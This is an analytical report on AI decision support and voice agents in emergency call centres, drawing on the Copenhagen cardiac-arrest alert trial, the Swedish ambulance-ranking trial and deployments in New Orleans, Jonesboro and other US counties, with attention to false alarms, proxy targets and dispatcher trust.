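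Dispatchers probably also had less room to improve than in 2014. In the recordings from that year, they had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model flagged, or 85%. Four years later, they recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests without alerts. Dispatchers may have improved on their own. They may also have learned from the tool, since the same people handled calls in both groups, which Blomberg and colleagues list as a weakness.

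Other centres could have more to gain. The systematic review *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* found that dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of arrests across its studies. The range was 14.1% to 96.9%, partly because the studies defined recognition differently. In Sweden, by contrast, *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024) compared a model with dispatchers on 851 recorded arrest calls and found that the model recognised 86% and the dispatchers 84%. The model was faster, with a median recognition time of 72 seconds against 94.

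Limited room for improvement explains only part of the Copenhagen result. Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with the alert on their screens. When they did recognise an arrest, they did so 20 seconds after a visible alert, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden one. Accepting every visible alert at once would have made recognition about 20 seconds faster on average. Most dispatchers seem to have waited until the conversation convinced them, as they would have done without the software.

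False alarms may plausibly explain why dispatchers waited. About 82% of the alerts assigned to appear on screen were false, so a dispatcher who had seen several would have had reason to doubt the next one. But dispatchers were not overwhelmed by alerts, since the 2,581 visible ones averaged about five a day for the whole centre, which received more than 450 calls a day. If false alarms did cause the waiting, it was probably because they made the alerts less believable.

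The instructions also made dispatchers choose between ignoring the alert and immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. An 18% chance of cardiac arrest is a very good reason to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, but a dispatcher may reasonably hesitate to send a doctor on those odds. Instructing dispatchers to ask that question again might have produced a different result.

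Distrust is the hardest explanation to test because the trial recorded what dispatchers did but not what they thought. A dispatcher who ignored an alert may have distrusted the software in general or may have heard the patient talking in the background. The researchers later wrote that they should have taught dispatchers more about the model. They did not compare alerts that gave reasons with alerts that did not, so the trial cannot show whether giving reasons would have helped.

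Even perfect recognition would not have solved the problem of getting chest compressions started. Dispatchers in both groups recognised more than 90% of the arrests but began compression instructions in fewer than two-thirds. That rate could never be 100%, because some callers cannot reach the patient or are unable to help. In Byrsell's study of 936 Swedish arrest calls, dispatchers took a median of 113 seconds to recognise the arrest, and the first compressions under their guidance came at 240 seconds. He estimated that recognising every arrest within a minute could have saved 25 more lives, while starting compressions within 90 seconds could have saved 73.

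Byrsell also compared an older Swedish protocol with a new decision support system that dispatchers were trained to use. The share of cardiac arrest calls in which callers received guidance on compressions rose from 61% to 75%, but the median time to send an ambulance also rose, from 88 to 110 seconds. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a centre should consider better questioning and training before deciding it needs an alert.

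### Ranking patients who are waiting for the same ambulance

The second trial tested a more modest use of prediction. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, examined whether a risk score helped staff choose the sickest of several waiting low-priority patients when an ambulance became free. Staff in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland often face this choice. According to the protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), these patients are often elderly and have non-specific symptoms.

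Their model used gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. A tree splits patients with simple questions, such as whether they are over 80 and whether they have trouble breathing. The software fits one tree, measures the errors that remain, fits another tree to reduce those errors, and continues in this way. In simplified form, with *h* for the new tree and η for a small number that limits its influence:

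new prediction = old prediction + η × *h*(patient)

The model had 2,367 inputs. Of these, 1,432 recorded whether particular words and pairs of words appeared in the nurse's notes, and 861 recorded answers to scripted questions. The rest covered the type of call, the patient's age and gender, the location and the time. These inputs differed in kind from the Copenhagen model's because a nurse had already questioned the patient or caller and written down the answers.

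For each patient, the model predicted four outcomes:

- The ambulance crew would find something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness.
- The crew would drive to hospital with lights and sirens.
- The patient would receive treatment such as oxygen or medication, or the crew would alert the hospital in advance.
- The patient would be admitted to hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days.

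The researchers combined the predictions with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. In an invented example that ignores any rescaling, a patient with chances of 30%, 5%, 60% and 50% scores 4 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 2.40. A patient with chances of 15%, 3%, 80% and 80% scores 2.26. The first patient would rank higher, although the second is much more likely to be admitted.

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024. When an ambulance became free, the ambulance dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the other half, the software calculated the scores but hid them. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had assessed the patients before deciding. Dispatchers left out cases where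 distance or conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying in the cold, should determine who got the ambulance.

The primary outcome was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Crews normally measured these signs on arrival. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

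| Result | Score shown (660 cases) | Score hidden (585 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| First ambulance went to the patient the model ranked highest | 80.9% | 54.0% |

The odds ratio for improvement in the primary outcome was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047), or about one more correct choice for every 17 decisions. Staff did 6.8 percentage points better than chance without the score and 12.6 points better with it.

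The score clearly influenced decisions, unlike the Copenhagen alerts. Several differences between the trials could explain this. The Swedish staff had asked for the comparison and had to choose a patient. The patients already had similar priorities, so following the score carried less risk than sending a full cardiac arrest response. The staff's unaided choices were also close to chance, which left much more room for improvement. The trials differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

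Staff went against the model in about one case in five. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following it every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it counts an override as wrong whenever the other patient had a higher NEWS, even if the nurse had a good reason that vital signs do not capture.

The confidence marking made almost no difference to behaviour. Staff followed 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones. The marking was informative, because the model's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Staff would have done better to disagree only with low-confidence recommendations.

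Decisions were also faster when staff saw the scores. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. This may be a real benefit when patients have been waiting for half an hour or more, but it could also mean that staff discussed the patients less. The researchers found no statistically significant change in how often staff followed the score over the nearly four years. They estimated that the odds of following it fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07), which would amount to more than a fifth each year if the trend were real.

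### How firm the Swedish result is

The evidence for a benefit is fragile. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that some vital signs were missing and that they filled the gaps with a statistical method that uses random numbers. Starting that method from a different random number could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned to include 1,500 cases but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

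The two groups were also unequal in size, possibly because of staff behaviour. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because somebody compared the same patients again before an ambulance went to any of them. In 200 of those, the software had first hidden the score, and dispatchers may have repeated the request in the hope of seeing it. The researchers had written the software to keep repeated comparisons of the same patients in the same group, and they found no imbalance in the patients' characteristics, but this behaviour weakens the protection against bias that random assignment normally gives.

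The secondary results point in the same direction as the main one but are inconclusive. At the site with complete hospital data, staff with the risk score chose the patient with the worst combined outcome on the model's four predicted measures 69.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% without it. The average difference in NEWS between the chosen patient and those left waiting was 1.08 points with the risk score and 0.62 without it, but the change was not statistically significant. None of these measures shows whether patients recovered better because an ambulance reached them sooner.

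### When the training target is not urgency

A risk model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers choose. Databases don't record urgency directly, so developers use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. If the proxy differs from urgency, the model can predict the proxy accurately and still direct an ambulance to the wrong patient.

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, trained an earlier version of the Swedish model to predict admission to hospital, critical care, and death within two days. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. For admission, the model scored 0.73 and the nurses' priorities scored 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

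The nurses were not trying to predict admission, so this result does not necessarily mean they failed. A person with a severe allergic reaction needs an ambulance at once, yet may need little hospital care after the crew has treated them. An elderly patient with a slowly worsening infection may need a week in hospital but be able to wait an hour for transport. A model trained on admission would tend to rank the elderly patient first.

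The researchers calculated what would have happened in 2018 if the score alone had assigned priorities, with the same number of patients at each level.

| Patients given the lowest priority | Nurses' priorities | Model's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Received critical care in hospital | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Went to hospital with lights and sirens | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Received ambulance treatment or another listed intervention | 60.5% | 75.0% |

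The model was much better at keeping future critical care patients out of the lowest level. But among the 1,353 patients in that level, the number who needed an urgent journey to hospital would have risen from about 23 to about 83. The comparison may favour the nurses somewhat, because a crew may be more inclined to treat the patient and use the siren when it receives a high-priority call. Even so, a centre that looked only at the concordance indexes would have missed the problem.

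For the trial, Spangler and colleagues changed the proxies and gave the most weight to the crew's first findings. They judged the result by NEWS because it came from measurements rather than the outcomes used in training. This was sensible, but NEWS is also a proxy, and a patient having a heart attack can have nearly normal vital signs. Compared with dispatchers, the model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty, fever or infection, and general problems of old age. Breathing difficulty and fever directly affect the vital signs that NEWS counts, so some of the model's advantage could come from matching NEWS more closely than it matches urgency.

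Proxies were less of a problem in Copenhagen, because a cardiac arrest is itself the emergency that the dispatcher needs to recognise. Most calls have no such clear answer, so a centre buying a general risk score should ask which recorded outcomes the developers trained it to predict.

### How few tools have had a live test

Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, only the two trials described above tested a tool prospectively with dispatchers who could act on its output.

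| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Development of a model and testing on past data | 11 |
| Evaluation of an existing model on past calls | 2 |
| Simulated calls or invented scenarios | 3 |
| Randomised trial | 2 |

None of the 11 development studies did external validation, which means testing a model on independent data from elsewhere, and none assessed calibration. A model that works well in one city may fail in another with different questions, illnesses or dialects. Without a calibration check, a centre cannot use the threshold rule given earlier, because it does not know whether a score of 20% corresponds to a 20% risk.

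The overall accuracy figures in these studies can also hide the errors that matter. A model from Singapore was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and reduced over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1%, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. A South African model reached 95% accuracy on a test set of only 20 cases, where one more error would have reduced the figure to 90%. In Taiwan, a model for identifying severe road injuries was slightly less accurate than the dispatchers (75.0% against 76.8%).

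Lee and colleagues rated all 11 development studies and the MADLAD trial as having a high risk of bias, and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". These ratings deserve some caution because one reviewer made them, and the team added them only after peer reviewers asked. The team also excluded preprints and conference papers and did not follow up the references in the papers it found, so there may be other live tests. A vendor that claims its alert or score improves dispatch should be able to name one.

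## Automated voice agents that answer callers directly

A voice agent answers the caller first, and in many calls no dispatcher takes part. When software instead gives a dispatcher an alert or a risk score, the dispatcher is still on the call and can overrule it.

### From greeting to hang-up

Most voice agents work on a centre's non-emergency line, where a call runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent greets the caller, and a speech recogniser turns the reply into text.
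2. The software identifies the reason for the call, usually by fitting the text to types of request that the centre has set up. It may ask follow-up questions.
3. It answers the caller's question, texts a link, or records details such as an address.
4. It transfers the caller to a dispatcher or another office, or the call ends there.

In Jonesboro, Arkansas, an agent called Lezle first asks callers for their name and telephone number, according to Jonesboro Right Now. It can text a link to an online form, transfer the caller to another city or county office, or enter a routine incident in the dispatch centre's system so that an officer responds.

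How the call ends largely determines whether anyone notices a mistake. If the agent needlessly transfers a question about a parking ticket, a dispatcher loses a minute and knows that the agent made a mistake. If it records the wrong address for a noise complaint, the officer will probably find no noise there. But if it wrongly closes a call, no dispatcher has heard the caller, and the centre has only a record of a completed call. The caller may not notice either, because few people know which calls their police force sends an officer to.

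Centres check some of the agents' work. FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* reports that dispatchers in Anoka County, Minnesota, read the agent's transcripts to check that the details are accurate. In Lake County, Indiana, a staff member checks the agent, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, dispatchers review every call that requires public safety assistance, Police1 reports. That review could miss the most dangerous error, because dispatchers may never see a call that the agent has wrongly classed as needing no assistance.

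Suppose an agent closes 3,000 calls a month, three of which needed a dispatcher (these numbers are invented). Someone who listened to 100 randomly chosen closed calls would have only about a 10% chance of hearing any of the three.

### The crash callers in Craighead County

Terra Summers, a dispatcher in Craighead County, whose largest city is Jonesboro, told the local station K8 News that "in the very, very beginning" Lezle told some people reporting car accidents to file a report online. This was wrong because the centre sends an officer to every accident. Taylor retells the K8 News report and does not say how many callers were affected, how staff found out, or whether anyone was harmed.

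These callers probably dialled the number the city wanted them to. The City of Jonesboro's *Using 911* lists "Minor accident (no injury)" as a non-emergency, which directs those callers to the line Lezle answers. A driver who feels well after a collision may still have a head injury, and the cars may be blocking a lane, both of which an officer at the scene could notice.

The cause may have been a wrong rule rather than a hallucination. Some police forces take reports of minor crashes online, so the same instruction could be correct elsewhere. Local staff are best placed to find such errors before launch. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that dispatchers in Sparks, Nevada, helped write the transfer rules and the department tested them for four months. Jonesboro's police announced a two-day trial on 1 September 2026. Dispatchers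 were to monitor the agent throughout and could take over a call at once. This is a good safeguard, but monitoring the agent permanently would use up much of the labour it was meant to save.

Summers said that dispatchers now take errors to their administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. This works for errors that a dispatcher happens to see.

### What trigger words catch

As a safeguard, Lezle can also automatically transfer callers straight to a dispatcher when they say words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", according to Summers. Cristy Hundley, the centre's training coordinator, describes the same feature in KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

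Trigger words are easy to understand and test, and they can still work when a transcription error could ruin a summary. If the speech recogniser drops "not" from "he's not breathing", the word "breathing" still causes a transfer. But people also describe emergencies in words that are not on the list. The table tests those three words alone on some invented callers.

| Caller's words | Trigger word | What the caller needs |
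|---|---|---|
| "My husband's gone blue and I can't wake him" | None | A dispatcher immediately |
| "There's smoke coming out of next door's roof" | None | A dispatcher immediately |
| "Somebody's just driven into my car" | None | An officer |
| "Do I need a permit for a fire pit?" | "fire" | Information |
| "It's not an emergency, but my chest feels tight" | "emergency" | A dispatcher, whom the caller reaches by luck |

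A centre can add words to the list that triggers a transfer to a dispatcher. "Accident" would have caught many of the crash callers. "Blue" would catch the first caller in the table, but also anyone describing a blue car. The list should be long, because a missed emergency can be fatal and a needless transfer takes only a minute or two. However, each added word also sends more routine calls back to the dispatchers, which reduces the saving the centre bought the agent for.

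The San Diego County sheriff's voice agent considers the caller's whole statement instead of listening for keywords, the office's communications coordinator told Figueroa (2026) in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*. Calls it cannot classify go into a queue for a dispatcher. Software of this kind could recognise an emergency when a caller says a man has "gone blue", but staff can't read through it to see what it will miss, as they can with a word list. The queue also doesn't protect callers whose requests the software confidently misclassifies as routine. A centre could use both methods and let a trigger word override the classification.

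### The New Orleans crash question

New Orleans uses a voice agent on its 911 line for one kind of call. Karl Fasold, director of the Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 centre, says each car accident brings in about 20 or more calls. Those calls used to fill the queue, so someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind them.

The district describes the procedure in Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026).

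1. Someone has already reported a crash, and the centre has notified responders.
2. Another 911 call arrives from within 200 metres of that crash while every call-taker is busy.
3. The agent says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller gives any answer except "yes", in any language, the call returns to the queue for a person.
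5. If the caller says "yes", the agent replies that the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have further information to stay on the line, and tells everyone else that they may hang up.

The district told Fox News that the agent cannot end a call, send responders or set a priority, and that it is not a large language model. Its script is so narrow that it has little opportunity to hallucinate. Its errors are likely to be misclassifications, though "yes" is much easier to recognise than a street name. The default in step 4 also makes many of these errors harmless, because silence, a scream or a garbled answer should all send the caller to a person.

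Callers who say "yes" and hang up have less protection than those who hang up while waiting in the queue for a person. Callers in the queue can still expect a call back. A call that ends after a "yes" does not count as abandoned, "so we don't have to try to call you back", as Fasold explained in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The centre keeps the recording for investigators, but nobody needs to listen to it that day.

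### Conflicting accounts of the tool

The best-supported starting date is autumn 2023. In June 2023 the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) planned to deploy the tool in the fourth quarter, and in 2026 it said it had used the tool since that autumn. Fasold's first statement on the subject, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* (August 2026), gives "the past two years", probably a loose description of nearly three. *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (Wood, 2024) reported in July 2024 that the district was testing the tool. The Daily Wire's launch date of late July 2026 is clearly wrong.

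Accounts also differ on whether the agent answers only when all call-takers are busy. The district says it does, and Fasold had described the same condition earlier, in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, so he did not invent it to answer critics. But GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint of a 2026 report from The Times-Picayune, reports that anyone calling from within 200 metres of a live accident is "immediately routed" to the agent. The district's account of the policy is more likely to be correct, since it has been consistent and comes from the people who run the system, but only the call logs could show whether the software always follows that policy.

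A much larger error appeared in the *Shreveport Times*. Tyler's (2026) *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, whose headline continued "instead of a human", described the tool as new and still in testing. Further down, however, the article said that AI would only direct emergency calls to a dispatcher. It is dated 28 July, but the district says that it appeared on 6 August and that the reporter had not contacted the centre. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), and worried residents called council members and the mayor's office.

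On 10 August, after complaints from the district, editors at the newspaper's parent company changed the headline to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* and added the conditions under which the agent acts. By the next morning the newspaper had apologised. In an editor's note, which the district reproduces in *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026), the newspaper admitted that the original "did not meet our editorial standards". The apology establishes that New Orleans had not replaced its call-takers with AI, but it does not show how safe the tool is for the callers it does answer.

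### A new emergency near an old crash

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, or several city blocks. In a busy district, hundreds of people inside it may have nothing to do with the crash. The rule therefore depends on locating the caller's phone reasonably accurately and on staff closing old crash records promptly. Above all, the caller must be able to tell whether the accident they see is the one the centre already knows about.

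Someone having a heart attack in a nearby flat should still get through, because they will answer "no" and lose only a few seconds, provided they keep their place in the queue. A second collision at the same junction is more dangerous, because a witness who hears "Are you calling about the accident at this corner?" may honestly answer "yes", learn that 911 is aware of it, and hang up. The original crash can also get worse after the first call. A driver who was walking about may have collapsed, or a car may have caught fire.

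Inviting callers to stay on the line if they have further information helps, but callers who have not seen the incident record cannot know which information is new. A call-taker would instead ask what the caller can see now.

In the Bourbon Street attack on 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into New Year crowds and killed 14 people. According to Fasold, in the Times-Picayune report that GovTech reprinted, the agent took the first two 911 calls and then passed them to a person. The attack was treated as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

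Both calls reached a person, and nothing in Fasold's account suggests that the 20 seconds delayed the response. "Hit-and-run" is a reasonable first description of a truck striking pedestrians, and a call-taker might have chosen it too. The account does not make clear whether software or a person applied the label.

It is unclear why the agent took those calls. Under the district's rule, it may answer only when the centre already has a crash on record within 200 metres and every call-taker is busy. Both conditions could have been met on New Year's night, but the report mentions no earlier crash. If there was none, the agent was answering more calls than the published rule allows.

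A vehicle attack also produces the kind of surge the tool was built to reduce, with many calls from one place about what looks like a traffic accident. A witness might well say "yes" when asked about an accident on Bourbon Street. If that witness had also seen the driver get out with a gun, the centre would need them to stay on the line.

The district says it reviewed every call the agent handled in the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Its spokesman said that "100 percent were processed properly", but IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* notes that the district did not define "properly". If it means the agent followed the script, a call in which the caller said "yes" about the wrong crash would count as a success. The sample is also fairly small for detecting rare errors. *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction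 in Redundant Calls*, published by the supplier, Carbyne, reports about 3,500 events in a 90-day period. If the review covered about that many calls, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,200 (the usual 95% limit is 3 ÷ 3,500).

Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, objects that missing a single case would put a life at risk. He is right, but a queue full of duplicate crash reports also puts lives at risk by delaying other callers. Carbyne claims that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average, which matters for a patient in cardiac arrest. Weighing that gain against the risk would require a count of callers who said "yes" but should have reached a person.

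Fasold distinguishes between the two phone numbers his district runs. He told Axios he would readily use AI on 311, the city's non-emergency line, because an error there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". About half of 311 calls are requests for information, so he is probably right about most of them. The distinction works less well for a police non-emergency line, as people calling about crashes in Craighead County found.

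### Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine

The New Orleans agent does not tell 911 callers that it is an AI system, although GovTech describes the voice as obviously not human. The district also did not plan to announce the launch of its 311 agent. In Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, by contrast, an agent introduced itself during a test call as "an automated AI assistant for the non-emergency line", according to TMJ4's *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls*.

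As with machine translation of texts, callers who know they are dealing with an automated system can adapt, and on the telephone they can also ask for a person. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that callers in Norfolk, Virginia, can do this by saying "I want to speak to an agent," but a caller who believes a person has answered has no reason to say it.

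An agent's voice and name can encourage callers to believe it is human. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports that Norfolk's agent has a female-sounding voice and, according to the centre's manager, holds a normal conversation. Jonesboro named its agent Lezle as a tribute to a dispatcher who died in 2023, but the name can still mislead a caller who hears only "Lezle".

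Some callers may hang up if they are told that they are speaking to a machine. In New Orleans, though, the callers who most need that notice are those about to hear that 911 already knows about the accident. If they know that no person has considered what they saw, they may be more likely to stay on the line and describe it.

### Claimed reductions in call load

Centres and suppliers have published many figures on the calls that agents handle in place of dispatchers. NTIA gives two of the best known, for Monterey County and for Jeffcom 911 in Colorado. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, on the US government's 911 website, gives another in a case study of Arlington County, Virginia.

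| Place | Claimed effect | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey County, California | 2,920 of 9,635 calls resolved without a call-taker (30%) | April 2024 | The centre, quoted by NTIA |
| Jeffcom 911, Colorado | 40% fewer administrative calls at first, then a steady 33% | Year on year | The centre, reported by NTIA |
| Arlington County, Virginia | Over 4,000 fewer non-emergency calls | June to December 2023, against 2022 | The county's centre |
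| San Diego County, California | Almost 20% of non-emergency calls diverted | First week | The sheriff's office |
| Sparks, Nevada | 25% of non-emergency calls answered, about 1,500 | First two weeks | The police department |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Over 40% of non-emergency calls handled | First weeks | The centre |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | 56% lower non-emergency call load | 30 days | The centre, through K8 News |

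These percentages measure different things and should not be ranked. Monterey's is the share of calls reaching the AI system that the system resolved without a person, and NTIA puts the later average at 36%. Jeffcom's is a year-over-year drop, which could partly reflect other changes. San Diego's "diverted" calls include those that the agent passed to another office, where a person may have answered. NTIA lists the Monterey and Jeffcom results under "Proven Impact", but it took the figures from the centres and ran no controlled comparison.

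It is unclear how many calls the agent handles in New Orleans. Carbyne expects its tool to deal with six of every 20 calls about a crash, while the district told IBTimes UK that it handles between 15 and 18. The lower figure may count only the calls that the agent kept away from staff, and the higher one every call it answered. Fasold has estimated the time saved as at least two hours a day in total, and elsewhere as roughly an hour a day for each dispatcher. Both estimates can be right, because the first is a minimum, but the total saving remains unclear.

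There is less evidence that emergency callers benefit. Norfolk's manager hopes for faster responses but gave WTKR no data showing that they have become faster. In San Diego, people on the non-emergency line who needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier. Wait time is useful to measure, but a difference between two days could easily reflect a quiet shift.

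None of the figures in the table comes with a count of missed emergencies. A call the system wrongly closes reduces dispatchers' workload as much as one it closes correctly, so the people in Craighead County whom Lezle sent to an online form would have looked like part of the reduction in workload. If one in 1,000 of the calls that Monterey's system resolved in April 2024 had needed a dispatcher, about three people would have gone without one that month, and the centre would still have reported a 30% reduction.

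## Why dispatchers misjudge outputs they cannot inspect

A voice agent can close a call without a dispatcher, but most other AI tools leave the decision to a person. This protects callers only if the dispatcher can tell right outputs from wrong ones, often within seconds. Dispatchers who can't inspect an output may accept one they should have questioned or dismiss one that could have helped.

### Where opacity comes from

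| Source of opacity | What would reduce it | Must the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too complex to read | A simpler model, such as a points score | Yes |
| The supplier withholds data or test results | Disclosure, or an independent test | No |
| The screen hides the evidence | Showing the transcript, the probability or the words that mattered | No |

The Copenhagen cardiac arrest tool had all of these problems. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues examined it in workshops with philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists (*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, 2021). They excluded the supplier to avoid a conflict of interest, but two of the 40 authors had also worked on the Copenhagen trial, so the assessment was only partly independent.

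The tool used neural networks, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. Replacing such a model with a simpler one sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction*, Wallstén, Axton and colleagues (2023) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden worked with a model that predicts how badly a patient is injured. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted points for findings such as high age and converts the total into a probability, did about as well as a neural network. But a simple method is readable only if it has few inputs. The Swedish model that ranked waiting patients consisted of small decision trees that were each easy to read, but it had 2,367 inputs, so nobody could follow the whole model.

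Zicari and colleagues had signed no confidentiality agreement with the supplier and did not see the details of the model. Without those details, and because the calls contained personal data, they could not rebuild it. However, the trial's researchers gave them an anonymised table of recognition times and confirmed outcomes, which they used to reproduce the trial's findings. Outsiders can therefore check how often a closed model is right if someone releases the results. The supplier of the Ohio translation service had given the centre no such results.

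*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the on-screen alert showed neither its confidence level nor which part of the conversation had triggered it. The software had already calculated a probability, so the centre could have displayed it without changing the model.

Some facts about the Copenhagen tool would have changed how a sensible dispatcher read its alerts:

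- The final version used only words. An earlier version also used background sounds, but passing buses and scraping chairs resembled a dying patient's gasps and caused many false alarms. A dispatcher who heard gasping and saw no alert should not have felt reassured, because the software had ignored the sound.
- The model processed the dispatcher's words as well as the caller's. Once a dispatcher suspected an arrest and began asking about it, those questions could themselves help to trigger the alert. Anyone who took it for an independent second opinion would have counted their own suspicion twice.
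- It missed more arrests when the caller was away from the patient, spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect.

None of this requires an understanding of neural networks, and a trainer could explain it in ten minutes.

### What appropriate trust means

Appropriate trust means relying on a tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

| | Dispatcher follows | Dispatcher overrules |
|---|---|---|
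| **Tool is right** | Appropriate: a true alert leads to chest compressions | Disuse: the dispatcher dismisses a true alert, and compressions start late |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance: the dispatcher accepts "Elder Street", and the crew goes to the wrong place | Appropriate: the dispatcher hears the patient talking and dismisses a false alert |

Automation bias makes people over-rely on a tool, so they follow its wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because it did not flag it (an error of omission). The table has no cell for omissions, since they involve no output to follow or overrule, and centres can easily forget to count them.

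A single percentage is a poor measure of appropriate trust. Suppose that 18 of 100 alerts are true, as in Copenhagen. A dispatcher who ignored them all would make the right choice 82 times, and 18 patients in cardiac arrest would lose whatever benefit the alert could have brought. Two rates are more informative:

Appropriate reliance = right outputs followed ÷ all right outputs

Appropriate overruling = wrong outputs overruled ÷ all wrong outputs

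The dispatcher who ignores everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

The rate at which dispatchers agree with a tool's outputs can overstate how much they rely on it. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised about nine in ten flagged cardiac arrests even when the alert was hidden, so most of those who appeared to follow it would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

### How opacity causes both errors

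If nothing on the screen separates true outputs from false ones, a dispatcher who relies on the output alone has to treat them all the same way. The natural response is to accept every transcript when transcripts are nearly always right, and to carry on as before after every alert when four in five alerts are false. This works on most calls, but it means accepting the few transcripts that are wrong and disregarding the alerts that are true.

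This suggests that dispatchers will tend to rely too much on generative tools and ignore alerts for rare events. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that fluent, confident wording may make an output seem more reliable than it is. It describes this effect as plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

Fear of blame can lead dispatchers to accept alerts or to resist the software. Zicari and colleagues point out that a dispatcher who ignores a true alert must later justify doing so, which is hard without knowing what triggered it, so accepting an alert may feel safer. But dispatchers may resist software that managers present as a way to catch their failures. The researchers wondered whether presenting it as a chance to learn would have worked better.

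The researchers' other hypotheses for the low uptake in Copenhagen included too many false alarms and an alert that was easy to overlook. Another was that dispatchers had no part in designing the system, but the paper earlier describes workshops in which they helped design the alert. Both could be true if "system" means the model, but a centre can't learn from this case whether involving staff builds trust.

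The sources also disagree about what dispatchers had to do when an alert appeared. The trial report describes a choice between ignoring the alert and sending a full cardiac arrest response. Zicari and colleagues and Amann and colleagues both say dispatchers were told to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If that is correct, acting on an alert took only a few seconds, and reluctance to send a doctor on weak evidence explains less of the trial's disappointing result than it otherwise would.

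One radical answer to disuse is to require dispatchers to obey the model's alerts. Zicari and colleagues argue that letting dispatchers ignore alerts can be expected to lead to more deaths, because the model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did. Their argument covers only patients in arrest, but obeying every alert would also have sent many extra ambulances to people who were not in arrest. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can harm other patients by tying up crews.

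### Why experience does not correct the error

People usually learn how far to trust a tool by seeing whether its outputs were right. Zicari and colleagues reported that Copenhagen had no structured way for ambulance crews to tell dispatchers what they had found.

Individual dispatchers also see too few cases to judge how often the alerts are right. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, each of whom handled 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. The software displayed 2,581 alerts during the 16-month trial, or about 40 per dispatcher, of which about seven were true. Even a dispatcher who learned the outcome of all 40 could conclude only that between 9% and 32% of alerts were true (a 95% interval).

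Cases that could have given dispatchers a reason to trust the tool were even rarer. Unaided dispatchers missed only about one in ten of the cardiac arrests the tool flagged, so each dispatcher would have handled, on average, fewer than one call in the whole trial where the alert was right and their own judgement would have failed. Without feedback, a dispatcher who did handle such a call would not have known it.

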